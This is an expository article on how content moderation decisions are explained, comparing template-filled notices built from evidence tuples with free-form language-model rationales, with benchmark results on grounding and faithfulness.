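# Template-based explanations of content moderation decisions: faithfulness, reproducibility and post-hoc rationalisation

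## Moderation decisions and the texts that explain them

A template-based explanation of a moderation decision is a text that a program assembles by inserting recorded evidence into fixed sentences. The main alternative is a free-form rationale, which a language model writes without a template. Both are meant to explain why an online platform acted on a post or the account behind it.

Content moderation means checking what users publish against the law and the platform's own rules, and acting on what breaks them. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a primer for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes the definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers demoting a post (showing it to fewer people), cutting off the income from it, disabling access to it, removing it, and suspending or closing the account. Platforms also label posts and hide some of them from minors.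 Keeping a post up is also a decision, at least when someone has reported it, and the person who reported it may want a reason as much as someone whose post was removed.

### How a case reaches a decision

The rules are written policies, which on a large platform run to tens of thousands of words and are often vague. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) gives an example from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations banned "support or praise" for them, and the company removed a post under this policy because of a quotation falsely attributed to Joseph Goebbels. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, objected that the rule gave no examples of support or praise and did not list the people and organisations it covered. Whoever applied the rule therefore had to decide what counted as praise.

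A case starts when another user reports a post or when software picks it out. The long-standing software for this is a classifier, a model that engineers train on posts which people have already labelled as violating or not. Given a new post, the classifier returns a score *s*, usually between 0 and 1, and the platform compares the score with thresholds of its own choosing. With invented numbers, a simple arrangement would be:

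- remove the post if *s* ≥ 0.9
- send it to a human reviewer if 0.6 ≤ *s* < 0.9
- leave it up if *s* < 0.6

Raising the threshold for removal usually raises precision and lowers recall. Precision is the share of removals that were right, TP / (TP + FP), where TP counts the violating posts that the system removed and FP the innocent ones. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system caught, TP / (TP + FN), where FN counts those it missed. As Huang points out, the choice between precision and recall is a choice about how much good speech to lose to stop bad speech, and the two numbers don't determine how to make it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one enforcement action in twelve was a mistake.

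A classifier outputs a score without a reason. Wisniak adds that most such models learn from people's labels, not from the text of the policy. When a platform removes a post based on a classifier's score and cites a numbered rule in its notice to the author, that rule may have influenced the decision only indirectly, through the people who labelled the training posts.

To moderate with a language model, the platform puts the relevant policy, in full or in part, into a prompt together with the post and asks whether the post breaks it. The model writes an answer, and also a reason if instructed to. Changing a rule takes an edit to the prompt instead of a new round of labelling and training. However, Huang notes that language models are slower and cost more per post than classifiers, and cites a study in which accuracy fell once the prompt held several policies. For this reason, Wisniak describes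 a layered design, in which cheap tools handle spam and the like and pass more complex cases to a language model. Cases that remain doubtful can then go to people. An operator can estimate how doubtful a case is from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or by asking it the same question several times and counting the disagreements.

Ordinary human reviewers spend about 10 to 30 seconds on each item, according to figures Huang collected. In mid-2026, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests. Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

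Meta and its employees disagree about how well this is working. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users have a harder time getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be correct, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while the remaining errors are concentrated in a few languages or topics.

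An author who disagrees with a decision can appeal, in the first place to the platform. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts for people, without a matching commitment for single posts. In the EU, users can also turn to outside dispute bodies. One of these, the Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, as Glismann reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026). (Users choose which cases to bring, so this number gives no error rate for moderation in general.)

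### The people who read an explanation

The post's author wants to understand the decision and perhaps contest it. "You broke our rules on hate speech" gives her almost nothing to answer. If the notice identifies the words at issue, she can reply that she was quoting someone else, or that the word means something different where she lives. EU law requires platforms to send her a statement of reasons, which must contain clear and specific information, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Meta (2026) has also introduced an AI support assistant that helps people understand, among other things, why a post was removed and how to appeal.

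A moderator with 10 to 30 seconds to review a post needs to see which words matter and which rule they may break, so they can quickly check the machine's decision against the post. Wisniak lists detailed written explanations for reviewers among the proposed uses of language models, but it is doubtful that more detail helps at this speed. A reviewer who reads a fluent paragraph first has less time left for the post and may already have partly accepted the conclusion.

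Appeal bodies and auditors have to reconstruct a case weeks or months later. They need to know the wording of the rule on the day of the decision, the model version, the score, the threshold, and whether a person looked at the post before the platform acted. This need is regular, because the largest platforms in the EU must undergo an audit at least once a year. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, writing as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, count better explanations to users among the possible gains from Meta's new systems. They also ask for independent oversight of how decisions are made, which a well-worded notice to the post's author does not provide.

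Engineers rarely care about a single post. In late 2025 a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). To trace a fault like that, an engineer has to know which component went wrong and what the affected cases have in common. Ten thousand records with the same wrong value in the same field would be a much better lead than ten thousand paragraphs, each worded differently.

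### One removal, two explanations

Suppose a user writes: "Another Lutheran family on our street. These people are vermin." The platform removes the post under a rule against comparing people to animals because of their religion. (The post, the rule and everything that follows from them here are invented.) A program that fills a template might send the author this:

> We removed your post under rule 4.2 (dehumanising comparisons). The words "These people are vermin" refer to "Another Lutheran family", whom rule 4.2 protects on the basis of religion.

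A language model might write this instead:

> Your post describes a Lutheran family as vermin and treats their arrival as an invasion. Comparisons like this deny people's dignity and can make neighbours feel unsafe, so we have taken the post down.

The first text was generated from an evidence tuple, a structured record of the grounds for the decision, with one value for each named field: the rule, the target, the protected characteristic and the quoted words. The program copied those values into the gaps of a fixed sentence and could not add anything. The language model, which had no such restriction, turned the resentful "Another", for which the template has no gap, into "an invasion". This is arguably more than the author wrote.

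The restriction on the program guarantees only that the text matches the record. If the record is wrong, or if the platform reached its decision without using the record, the text will look just as authoritative.

### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation can be "good" or "accurate" in at least four senses. It is grounded if its claims about the post are true. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. It is reproducible if running the same case again gives the same decision and the same explanation. In this example, the same case means the same post, rules, model and settings.

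These come apart completely. Each of the following notices about the Lutheran post has one of the properties and lacks the other three.

- "Your post mentions a street." This is grounded, since the post does mention one. Nobody would accept it as a reason for removal, the street had no influence on the decision, and the language model that produced the remark comes up with a different one on the next run.
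- "Your post urges neighbours to force a family out of their home." Someone who has only the notice to go by will probably find this convincing. But the post contains no such call, the removal rested on the word "vermin", and the claim disappears when the model runs again.
- "Your post uses 'street', a slur against Lutherans." Suppose that the model did make this bizarre mistake, on this one run, and removed the post because of it. The notice is then false of the post, absurd to any reader, and gone on the second run, and yet it is a faithful report of what happened. An engineer would rather have this notice than any of the others.
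- "Your post advertises counterfeit watches." A classifier with fixed settings removes the post every time, and a faulty program prints this sentence after every removal. The result is perfectly reproducible. It is also false, unconvincing to anyone who has seen the post, and unconnected with the decision.

Real explanations are seldom this lopsided, and the troublesome ones have several of the properties at once. The post behind the two notices about rule 4.2 and the "invasion" might have been removed by a classifier that gives a high score to any post containing the word "vermin", even a complaint about rats in a cellar. The template text would still be true of the post, and both texts would still be convincing. Neither would be faithful, because both mention the family's religion, which made no difference to the outcome. A reader could not discover this from the notices alone and would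 have to test the system, for instance with a post that calls rats vermin.

### Why the reasons matter in hard cases

Huang argues that many of the moderation cases people care about have no clear answer. If every case had one, a platform could perhaps concentrate on getting answers right and treat explanations as optional. One of Huang's examples is the post "William is such a Cheesehead". An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may read it as a slur from the Second World War. In another example, Facebook applied its rule on child nudity to remove the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and later restored it for its historical importance. The facts of that case were clear, but two defensible values conflicted.

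Researchers usually measure a moderation system's accuracy against the judgement of human moderators, but in hard cases the moderators disagree. Huang therefore proposes different standards for easy and hard cases. Decisions in easy cases should be accurate, fast and transparent. In hard cases, a decision's legitimacy, meaning whether the people subject to the platform's power have grounds to accept it, depends on the quality of the reasons and on whether users could take part in the process. On this view, reducing the error rate is not enough. Accuracy still matters in hard cases, though, since a reason that misdescribes the post is a poor reason even when the rule is contested.

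Huang is optimistic that language models can supply reasons for moderation decisions, including those made by other moderators. The evidence includes research in which models explained highly contextual cases well after humans had told them the outcome, even though the models might not have understood those cases unaided. Huang also cites a finding that model-written explanations "look quite convincing to users", which is evidence that they are plausible. A model that is given only the verdict has no access to the moderator's grounds and can match them only by guessing correctly. If reasons make a hard decision legitimate, it seems to matter a good deal whether anyone based the decision on them.

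## What evidence tuples and templates are

Whether a moderation decision is based on its stated reason depends on how the system produces both. In the simplest system, a program extracts evidence from the post, decides from that evidence alone, and then prints the evidence in a notice. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) presents a system that does the first two steps. The paper's main example is an insult that breaks no rule.

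### From a policy sentence to a notice

Suppose a classifier is trained on two labelled posts, the abusive "Immigrants are parasites" and the harmless "I love artists", and must then classify "Artists are parasites". The two examples don't determine the label. Adding "I hate immigrants" (abusive) and "I hate artists" (not abusive) makes "not abusive" the better guess, but only because every abusive post so far contains the word "immigrants". A model trained this way may simply learn to react to group names.

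A moderator can check the policy instead of guessing. The policy in this example, adapted from Facebook's, prohibits "posts containing dehumanising comparisons targeted to a group based on their protected characteristics". Its list of protected characteristics includes immigration status but no professions, so it prohibits "Immigrants are parasites" but permits "Artists are parasites".

Calabrese and colleagues turn the policy sentence into three slots, which the two posts fill differently:

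| Slot | "Immigrants are parasites" | "Artists are parasites" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Immigrants | Artists |
| Protected characteristic | Immigrants | (empty) |
| Dehumanising comparison | are parasites | are parasites |

"Immigrants" appears twice because the word both names the target and shows why the policy protects it. Other posts use different words for these. In one post in the dataset, about a friend's little girl who "is mixed race", the girl is the target and "is mixed race" fills the slot for the protected characteristic.

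A post breaks the rule on dehumanising comparisons only if all three slots have a value. The other rules in the policy work the same way. The rule on threats needs a target, a protected characteristic and threatening words such as "should be shot". The rule on support for hate crimes has only two slots, one for a hateful person, organisation or event and one for words of support for it. A post violates the policy if it fills every slot of at least one rule.

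The one exception is counter-speech, in which someone repeats a hateful claim to reject it. "It's nonsense to say that immigrants are parasites" fills all three slots but shouldn't be removed. Calabrese and colleagues therefore add a slot for negative stance, which here holds "It's nonsense to say". If that slot is filled, the post is not a violation.

In notation, let *x* be the post and *g* the extractor. The evidence tuple is *E* = *g*(*x*), which in this case has four slots, *E* = (*t*, *p*, *c*, *n*), for target, protected characteristic, comparison and negative stance. The decision rule *f* turns the tuple into a decision *d* = *f*(*E*):

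- remove, if *t*, *p* and *c* all have values and *n* is empty
- keep, in every other case

The last step is the text, *T*(*E*, *d*). The program selects the template according to the decision (and, for posts that stay up, according to which slots are empty). Calabrese and colleagues stop at the tagged words, but a platform could print this for the author of the first post:

> We removed your post. It makes a dehumanising comparison ("are parasites") about a target ("Immigrants") with a protected characteristic ("Immigrants").

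Someone who had reported the second post might get this:

> We did not remove the post you reported. It makes a dehumanising comparison ("are parasites") about a target ("Artists"), but we found no protected characteristic.

The first notice repeats "Immigrants", which is clumsy. To print "immigration status" instead, the program needs a table that links groups to characteristics, or an extractor that picks the characteristic from a list. A slot can therefore hold either words copied from the post or an option the designers wrote in advance. It helps to know which kind of value a slot holds, because copied words can come from the wrong part of the post and a listed option can be the wrong category.

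The rule *f* in this example is simple enough to apply by hand. The hard questions are whether "parasites" is dehumanising and whether the policy protects immigrants, and the extractor *g* resolves both before *f* runs. If the platform decided to protect professions as well, engineers would have to retrain or re-instruct *g*, while *f* would not change. If the extractor instead recorded only who the target is, and *f* contained the list of protected groups, the same policy change would take one new line in the list. Systems with an "explicit decision rule" can therefore differ a lot in how much of the policy the rule contains.

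### Decision rules for real policies

Platform policies usually need more than four slots and two outcomes. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate images together with text, sorts the parts of a policy into rules about content (what the post shows), context (the conditions of review) and justification (the purpose of posting). For instance, a policy might prohibit a violent picture shared to mock the victim, allow it when shared to condemn the violence, and otherwise put it behind a sensitivity screen. A tuple for *RuleSafe-VL* would need a slot for purpose, which the words of the post often leave open. Negative stance has the same problem to a lesser degree.

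The decision rule can also be a vote among past cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Its extractor, trained on 100,000 annotated posts and then frozen, fills five fields: suspicious passages quoted from the post, a summary of its core claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression. A second frozen model converts the filled fields into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar content close together. The program then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each of the 16 counts as one vote for its own label if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold stored with that case. The program assigns the label with the most votes, or sends the post to a person if no case reaches its threshold.

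This is close to *d* = *f*(*E*), since no language model is used once the fields are filled. But the library, *L*, is a second input, so *d* = *f*(*E*, *L*) is more exact. When the policy changes, staff relabel old cases and leave the models unchanged. An explanation that listed only the five fields would omit the precedents that determined the outcome, so a template for this system should have slots for them too.

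Evidence can also come from images. *SenBen* (2026), a benchmark of 13,999 frames from 157 films, records what a frame shows as a scene graph, such as an aggressive man linked by "hitting" to a distressed woman. Different platforms could apply their own thresholds to the same graph. *SenBen* contrasts scene graphs with explanations added afterwards and argues that with a scene graph "the output is the explanation". This is true of a moderation decision only if the platform computes the decision from the graph, which it need not do.

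### The same notice from a separate decision

A platform can also make the decision with a separate model, *d* = *h*(*x*), and fill in the tuple later. The two arrangements differ only in where *d* comes from:

- evidence first: *E* = *g*(*x*), then *d* = *f*(*E*), then *T*(*E*, *d*)
- decision first: *d* = *h*(*x*), then *E* = *g*(*x*) or *g*(*x*, *d*), then *T*(*E*, *d*)

In the second line, the extractor *g*(*x*, *d*) takes the decision *d* as input along with the post *x*. Suppose *h* is an ordinary classifier that gives "Immigrants are parasites" a score of 0.94 and removes it. The extractor then takes the post and the decision to remove it, and returns "Immigrants", "Immigrants" and "are parasites". The program prints exactly the notice shown above. Whenever *h*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)) and both extractors return the same tuple, the notices are identical.

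The arrangements behave differently on posts where *h* and *f* disagree. If the classifier also removes "Artists are parasites", because of the word "parasites", the slot for the protected characteristic stays empty and the removal template can't be completed. The program could stop and send the case to a reviewer. But if the engineers instruct the extractor to fill every slot for a post that the platform has removed, it will probably put something in the empty one.

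Working systems use both orders. Calabrese and colleagues (2022) put the slots first so that their output would be an "explanation of the final classification outcome rather than a post-hoc justification". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports tests in which a model first gives its decision on a post, then receives a request in a later turn for a two- or three-sentence explanation and verbatim quotations from the policy. The model is told to give only the justification for its conclusion, without describing its reasoning or any alternatives it considered.

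### How accurately models fill the slots

In either order, the notice is only as accurate as the extractor. To train and test one, Calabrese and colleagues made PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 English posts with annotated slots. About a quarter (900) are not hateful. The posts come from an earlier project in which people wrote sentences to fool a hate speech classifier, so they are harder than a random sample of social media. Most of the non-hateful posts either lack exactly one slot, like "Artists are parasites", or contain counter-speech.

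Three crowdworkers annotated each post, and they often marked different words. In posts that broke the rule against dehumanising comparisons, the longest word sequence shared by two annotators' markings of the comparison covered on average only 51% of the longer marking. Yet an expert who reviewed half of the annotations found over 96% of the markings for that slot acceptable. Both results make sense if a post can have several correct tuples. For example, one post called homosexuality the end of the family and predicted the legalisation of paedophilia. One annotator marked the first claim as the derogatory opinion, and another marked the second.

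Their model fills the slots in two steps. It first generates a sketch that lists the slots the post seems to contain, with a blank for each value. Then it takes the post and the sketch as input and fills in the blanks. A program applies the fixed procedure above to the filled slots to infer the intent (the rule the post breaks, or "not hateful").

The main measure was production F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over small links in the model's output and the human annotation, such as the link from "comparison" to "parasites". The correct tuple for "Immigrants are parasites" has four links between slots and words. An extractor that misses only the protected characteristic has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4, so its F1 on these links is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.86. (The full score also counts the links between the intent and its slots.) Despite this high score, the post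 would stay up, because *f* needs all three values.

The model's production F1 was 52.96 out of 100, and it got the whole structure exactly right for 13.88% of posts. On the simpler task of deciding whether a post was hateful, it reached an F1 of 74.84, against about 80 for RoBERTa, a plain classifier without slots. However, copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seed learned different things. In 2022, then, producing structured evidence seemed to lower F1 by about five points, and the evidence was wrong about half the time. The model sometimes filled a slot with a word that was not in the post.

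These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained two larger open models on PLEAD. The better one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, reached a production F1 of 69.93 and matched the whole annotation for 25.67% of posts. When filling slots, it identified the correct intent with an F1 above 75, compared with 57.17 for the 2022 model. Asking these models to fill slots rather than just classify lowered the intent F1 by only 2.1 points. On this kind of test, producing structured evidence now reduces performance much less than it once did.

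It is less clear whether the models learned what the slots mean. People insult different groups in different ways, and comparisons to parasites are more often about immigrants than about women. A model might tag "are parasites" as dehumanising only next to the groups it has seen it with. If it made this mistake with "Artists are parasites", the decision would still be correct, because the post stays up either way, but the notice would omit the comparison. To test for this, the same researchers built a benchmark of synthetic posts with unfamiliar combinations of targets and insults. Gemma's production F1 fell to 22.95. It rose to 44.98 when they replaced three quarters of the training data with synthetic posts that paired every target with every insult equally often. An expert checked a sample of the benchmark and found that the annotated structure fitted the post 69.5% of the time. A perfect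 score was therefore not possible, but imperfect labels can't explain a drop this large.

As a side effect, the new training data made the models more likely to tag slots in general. They also produced more false violations than before on posts that reject a hateful view, such as "It's nonsense to say that immigrants are parasites."

Both of these models needed training on annotated examples, but a platform might prefer to instruct a general-purpose model. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) compared the two approaches on two fields, the target group (from 24 options, including none) and the toxic words. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.70 on the group and 0.65 on the words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.67 and 0.53, and the reasoning model o4-mini had 0.59 and 0.49. Small models trained for each task did slightly better than GPT-4o, with 0.72 and 0.70. They are also much cheaper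 to run, so a platform with enough labelled data had little reason in 2025 to use a large model as its extractor.

More recent models still struggle to get a whole tuple right. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR-Hate*, tested GPT-5.4 on Chinese posts, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model had to find each target, the words that attack it (the "argument") and whether the attack is hateful. The exact score requires the same words as the annotation, and the overlap score gives credit for overlapping ones:

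| What has to be right | Exact F1 | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 54.17 | 65.83 |
| Argument | 18.87 | 62.10 |
| Target and argument together | 13.82 | 43.90 |
| Target, argument and hateful label | 10.60 | 31.47 |

Scores get lower down the table because errors accumulate. An extractor that filled each of three slots correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 73% of the time (0.9³). Lyu and colleagues had the model read each part of a post from three perspectives (victim, moderator and cultural bystander), then selected among the candidate tuples. This raised GPT-5.4's exact score for the full triple from 10.60 to 13.32 in Chinese, and from 2.61 to 15.81 in English.

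The exact-match scores overstate the problem. The main remaining error in *SPAR-Hate* was that the model marked too many words, and a notice that quotes "are parasites on this country" where the annotator marked "are parasites" wouldn't mislead readers. Human annotators disagree about boundaries too. The overlap score of 31.47 is harder to dismiss. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help reliably, since it gave no consistent advantage in finding the evidence words in *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a Persian benchmark that included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have come out since these tests and may do better.

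A more useful measure would be whether a marking is acceptable, even if someone else would have marked other words, which is how PLEAD's expert judged the crowdworkers. *HateMirage* (2026) comes closer to this by having annotators rate GPT-4's descriptions of each post's target, intent and implication from 1 to 5. Most ratings were between 4 and 5 for the target and between 3 and 4 for the implication, which a reader has to infer. A notice can probably identify whom a post attacks more reliably than what the post implies about them.

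### How much of the text is fixed

*Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation* (van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, 2005) defines a template-based system as one that maps non-linguistic input directly to a linguistic structure, which may contain gaps. Canned text is a template with no gaps. In the paper's example, the input records that train 306 leaves Aberdeen at 10:00, and the template is "[train] is leaving [town] now". The program may use this template only at about 10:00, just as a moderation program may use its removal sentence only if the decision *d* is "remove".

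Explanations of moderation decisions range from canned text to free-form rationales. Ordered by how much is fixed in advance, the main designs are:

| Design | Words that can vary | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Canned policy paragraph | None inside the paragraph | Policy staff write it; the decision selects it |
| Slot-filled sentence | The words in the gaps | The extractor, from the post or a list |
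| Model writing into a fixed schema | The content of each field | The model, within each field's limits |
| Model paraphrasing a tuple | All the wording | The model, with instructions to keep to the tuple |
| Free-form rationale | The wording and the points it covers | The model, guided by its prompt |

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which timed professional moderators with different kinds of explanation, gives a canned paragraph for "immigrants are parasites". The paragraph prohibits dehumanising "comparisons, generalisations or unqualified behavioural statements to or about insects". A post saying "Immigrants are cockroaches" would get the same paragraph. The paragraph can't misquote a post because it doesn't quote any, but it can be the wrong one for the post.

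A slot-filled sentence varies more, but the number of possible versions is limited. A post of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 unbroken sequences of words, so "Immigrants are parasites" contains 6. If the program accepts only such sequences, the removal notice with its three gaps has at most 6³ = 216 possible versions for this post. Almost all of them would be silly, but each would contain only the platform's wording and words the extractor selected from the post.

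With a fixed schema, how freely the model can write depends on the field. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a model to identify the targeted groups and rate a comment on ten survey items, such as whether it dehumanises anyone. The model may answer only with the letters of listed options, which leaves it even less freedom than copying words from the post. In *HateMirage*, the field names are fixed but the model fills the fields in its own words. For the parasites post it could write, under "implication", that immigrants live off other people's work. CaseLaw has both restricted and free fields, with quoted passages in one and a core claim of 150 to 200 words in another. This row of the table therefore overlaps with its neighbours, and readers can infer little from the term "structured output" alone about how much a model was free to make up.

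A paraphrasing model turns the finished tuple into prose. In *MoMoE* (2025), for example, a model writes short summaries of decision traces for Reddit moderators. Given the tuple for the first post, a paraphrasing model might write "Your post compares immigrants, whom our rules protect, to parasites", which reads better than the template. On another run, it might write that the post "portrays immigrants as a burden on society", although the tuple contains nothing about society. To prevent this, the platform would also need to check the prose against the tuple.

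In a free-form rationale the model also decides what to mention. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues point out that such text is not guaranteed to name the target, the abusive words or the intent, though a prompt can ask for them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes HARE, a framework that prompts a model to write out the target group and the implied meaning of a post before it assigns a label. The amount of fixed text is a separate design choice from the order of evidence and decision, since a free-form rationale can come before the decision and a slot-filled sentence can come after it.

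Researchers have long argued about whether templates are a poor substitute for text generation methods that use linguistic knowledge. When Reiter compared the two in *NLG vs. Templates* (1995), thousands of programs in everyday use produced text from templates or something similar, and probably fewer than ten used linguistic knowledge. Reiter wanted researchers to show where linguistic methods were worth the extra effort. Critics usually complained that templates were hard to maintain, gave monotonous output and contained no general knowledge of language. But templates also give full control over the quality of the output and avoid ungrammatical sentences, according to the *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017).

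Van Deemter and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between template-based and "real" text-generation systems, which differ only by degree, for example in how much of a template is fixed. One of their own template-based systems, GoalGetter, writes Dutch football reports from records such as (Ajax, Kluivert, minute 38, penalty). Its templates are syntax trees, each with a condition for its use, and functions fill the gaps according to context, so the same player can appear as "Kluivert", "the striker" or "he". Other template systems have grammatical rules that make a verb agree with its subject. Conversely, most supposedly "real" systems used shortcuts where linguists had no rule to offer.

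This seems right for moderation notices, but incomplete. A sentence that refers to "a group" reads badly when the target is "a breastfeeding woman", one of the targets in PLEAD. A program with a little grammar could fix that and still be a template system in every way that matters here. But in 2005 the alternatives to templates were mostly rules that people had written, or statistics for choosing among candidate sentences. A designer could look up why a program had chosen "the striker". Nobody wrote a rule that makes a language model choose "a burden on society", so replacing templates with a language model is a bigger change than gradually reducing the fixed part of the text.

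A template also doesn't guarantee identical wording. GoalGetter generates all the sentences that its templates and context allow, then picks one at random, because its designers wanted variety. A platform that wants the same tuple to always produce the same notice has to leave out the random choice.

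## Grounding: is the explanation true of the post?

A notice that comes out the same every time can still be wrong about the post in two ways. Its facts may be wrong, for example if it quotes words that the post doesn't contain. Or its facts may be right but its attribution wrong, meaning its description of the harm in those facts, such as who attacks whom and how. An explanation is fully grounded only if the facts and the attribution are both right.

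Suppose a user writes, "My landlord called immigrants parasites, so I moved out." A notice that quotes the words "immigrants" and "parasites" is accurate. If it adds that the user compared immigrants to parasites, it is wrong, because the landlord made that comparison.

Grounding is separate from faithfulness. If a spam filter removes a post for its link, and the notice cites a dehumanising comparison that is also in the post, the notice is grounded even though the comparison did not contribute to the removal. Anyone with the post, the notice and the policy can check grounding, but checking faithfulness usually requires access to the system.

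### Checking a rationale fact by fact

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, measured facts and attributions separately. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on memes. Each model wrote a free-form rationale and then labelled the meme harmful or not harmful. The memes came from four datasets, whose annotations also record something about the kind of harm:

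| Dataset | Memes | Subject | Reference for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 3,544 | COVID-19 | Type of target (individual, organisation, community or society) |
| Harm-P | 3,552 | US politics | Type of target, as in Harm-C |
| MAMI | 11,000 | Misogyny | Shaming, stereotype, objectification or violence |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | LGBTQ+ Pride movement | Stance |

To check the facts, a language model first splits the rationale into clauses and drops those that interpret the meme instead of describing it. It breaks the rest into atomic facts, each about a single entity, colour, number, relation or other attribute. A vision-language model then receives the meme with each fact and answers yes or no to whether the image supports it. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the answer for fact *i* is yes, and 0 if it is no. The visual evidence score of a rationale with *n* facts is

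VES = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

For example, one meme shows a man with a bottle of bleach and a caption that calls it medicine. One model mistook the bleach for cough drops. If its rationale contained four claims (there is a man, he holds a container, the container holds cough drops, the caption mentions medicine), the score would be 3/4.

To check the attribution, a language model acts as judge. It receives the rationale without the meme, with instructions to assume that every visual fact in it is true. The safety attribution score combines three error rates:

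- over-flagging (OF): the meme is benign, but the model calls it harmful and names a harm that isn't there
- under-flagging (UF): the meme is harmful, but the model calls it benign and its rationale finds no harm
- mis-attribution (MA): the model correctly calls the meme harmful, but gives the wrong target, type or stance

SAS = 1 − (OF + UF + MA) / 3

Wang and colleagues calculate this score only on rationales whose visual facts passed the first check, so that mistakes about the image don't count twice.

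The average can hide a high error rate on one measure. On PrideMM, the open model Qwen3-8B-VL had error rates of 10.3%, 13.0% and 45.1%, which gives a respectable-looking SAS of 77.2 out of 100. The last figure means that even when the model called a hateful meme hateful and described it accurately, it got the stance wrong almost half the time. The score is also lenient. The judge counts over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful reading. It counts under-flagging only if the rationale mentions something clearly harmful and then explains it away, so a model that overlooks a slur altogether loses no points.

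### Accuracy can rise while grounding falls

One might expect a model that labels memes more accurately to describe them more accurately too. These are some of the results on Harm-C, out of 100, for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL:

| Model and method | Accuracy | VES | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct prompting | 66.4 | 73.3 | 80.7 |
| 7B, U-CoT+ | 72.0 | 63.9 | 84.8 |
| 7B, Thyme | 78.9 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
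| 7B, TCG-RL | 78.0 | 94.5 | 82.7 |
| 32B, direct prompting | 60.5 | 69.1 | 87.5 |
| 32B, U-CoT+ | 72.6 | 59.1 | 87.3 |

With the smaller model, U-CoT+ raised accuracy on Harm-C by 5.6 points but lowered the evidence score by 9.4. On average, more than a third of the facts in its rationales had no support in the image. On the other three datasets, the evidence score fell by 3.5 to 8.0 points, while accuracy rose by less than one point or not at all.

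U-CoT+ resembles a system built on evidence tuples. It first converts the meme into structured text describing the visual content, the words on the image and the possible targets of hate, and then reasons from that text alone. If the first step mistakes bleach for cough drops, the later steps cannot use the image to correct the error. This probably explains part of the fall. Thyme instead trains the model to crop and enlarge parts of the image while it reasons. Its accuracy rose even more, but its evidence score was still slightly below that of direct prompting.

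Using a larger model didn't reliably improve the evidence score. With direct prompting, moving from 7B to 32B lowered it on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. In the newer Qwen3 family, moving from 8B to 32B raised it on all four, by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Attribution scores rose with size in both families, so larger models seem to get better at explaining why a meme is harmful without reliably getting better at describing what is in it. None of these is a frontier model, and the strongest current systems may well make fewer mistakes.

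The evidence score depends on the model that checks the facts, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, which can also misread images. Wang and colleagues report no comparison of its answers with human ones. In one of their worked examples, the caption was too blurred to read, and they relied on the checker's finding that the rationale had misquoted it. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, although a drop of nine or ten is harder to explain by checker error.

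### Training a model to stay grounded

The TCG-RL row in the table comes from tool-contrastive grounding reinforcement learning, a training method that Wang and colleagues propose. The model can crop, resize and rotate the image before it answers, and training rewards it for the correct label, the correct format and a high evidence score. Training also compares its rationale's evidence score with that of a rationale a fixed model wrote for the same meme without tools. The model gets a bonus if its score is higher by more than a set margin, and an equal penalty if its score is lower by more than that margin. The aim is to make the model inspect the image with tools only when that improves the description.

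Evidence scores rose from between 73.3 and 81.4 with direct prompting to between 94.5 and 97.8 on the four datasets. Accuracy also rose on all four. Attribution improved much less, by 0.2 points on Harm-P and 10.1 on MAMI. Reinforcement learning without the grounding rewards improved accuracy but slightly lowered the evidence score, so the gain in evidence scores came from rewarding grounding.

It is less clear how much the rationales improved, because the training reward and the test use the same fact-checking procedure. VES also works like precision without recall, because it counts the unsupported facts in a rationale and ignores whatever the rationale leaves out. On the bleach meme, the trained model correctly answered "harmful", and its rationale referred to "a political figure and a product". This wording avoids error by being vague, but a reader who saw only this rationale would not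 learn that the meme recommends drinking bleach.

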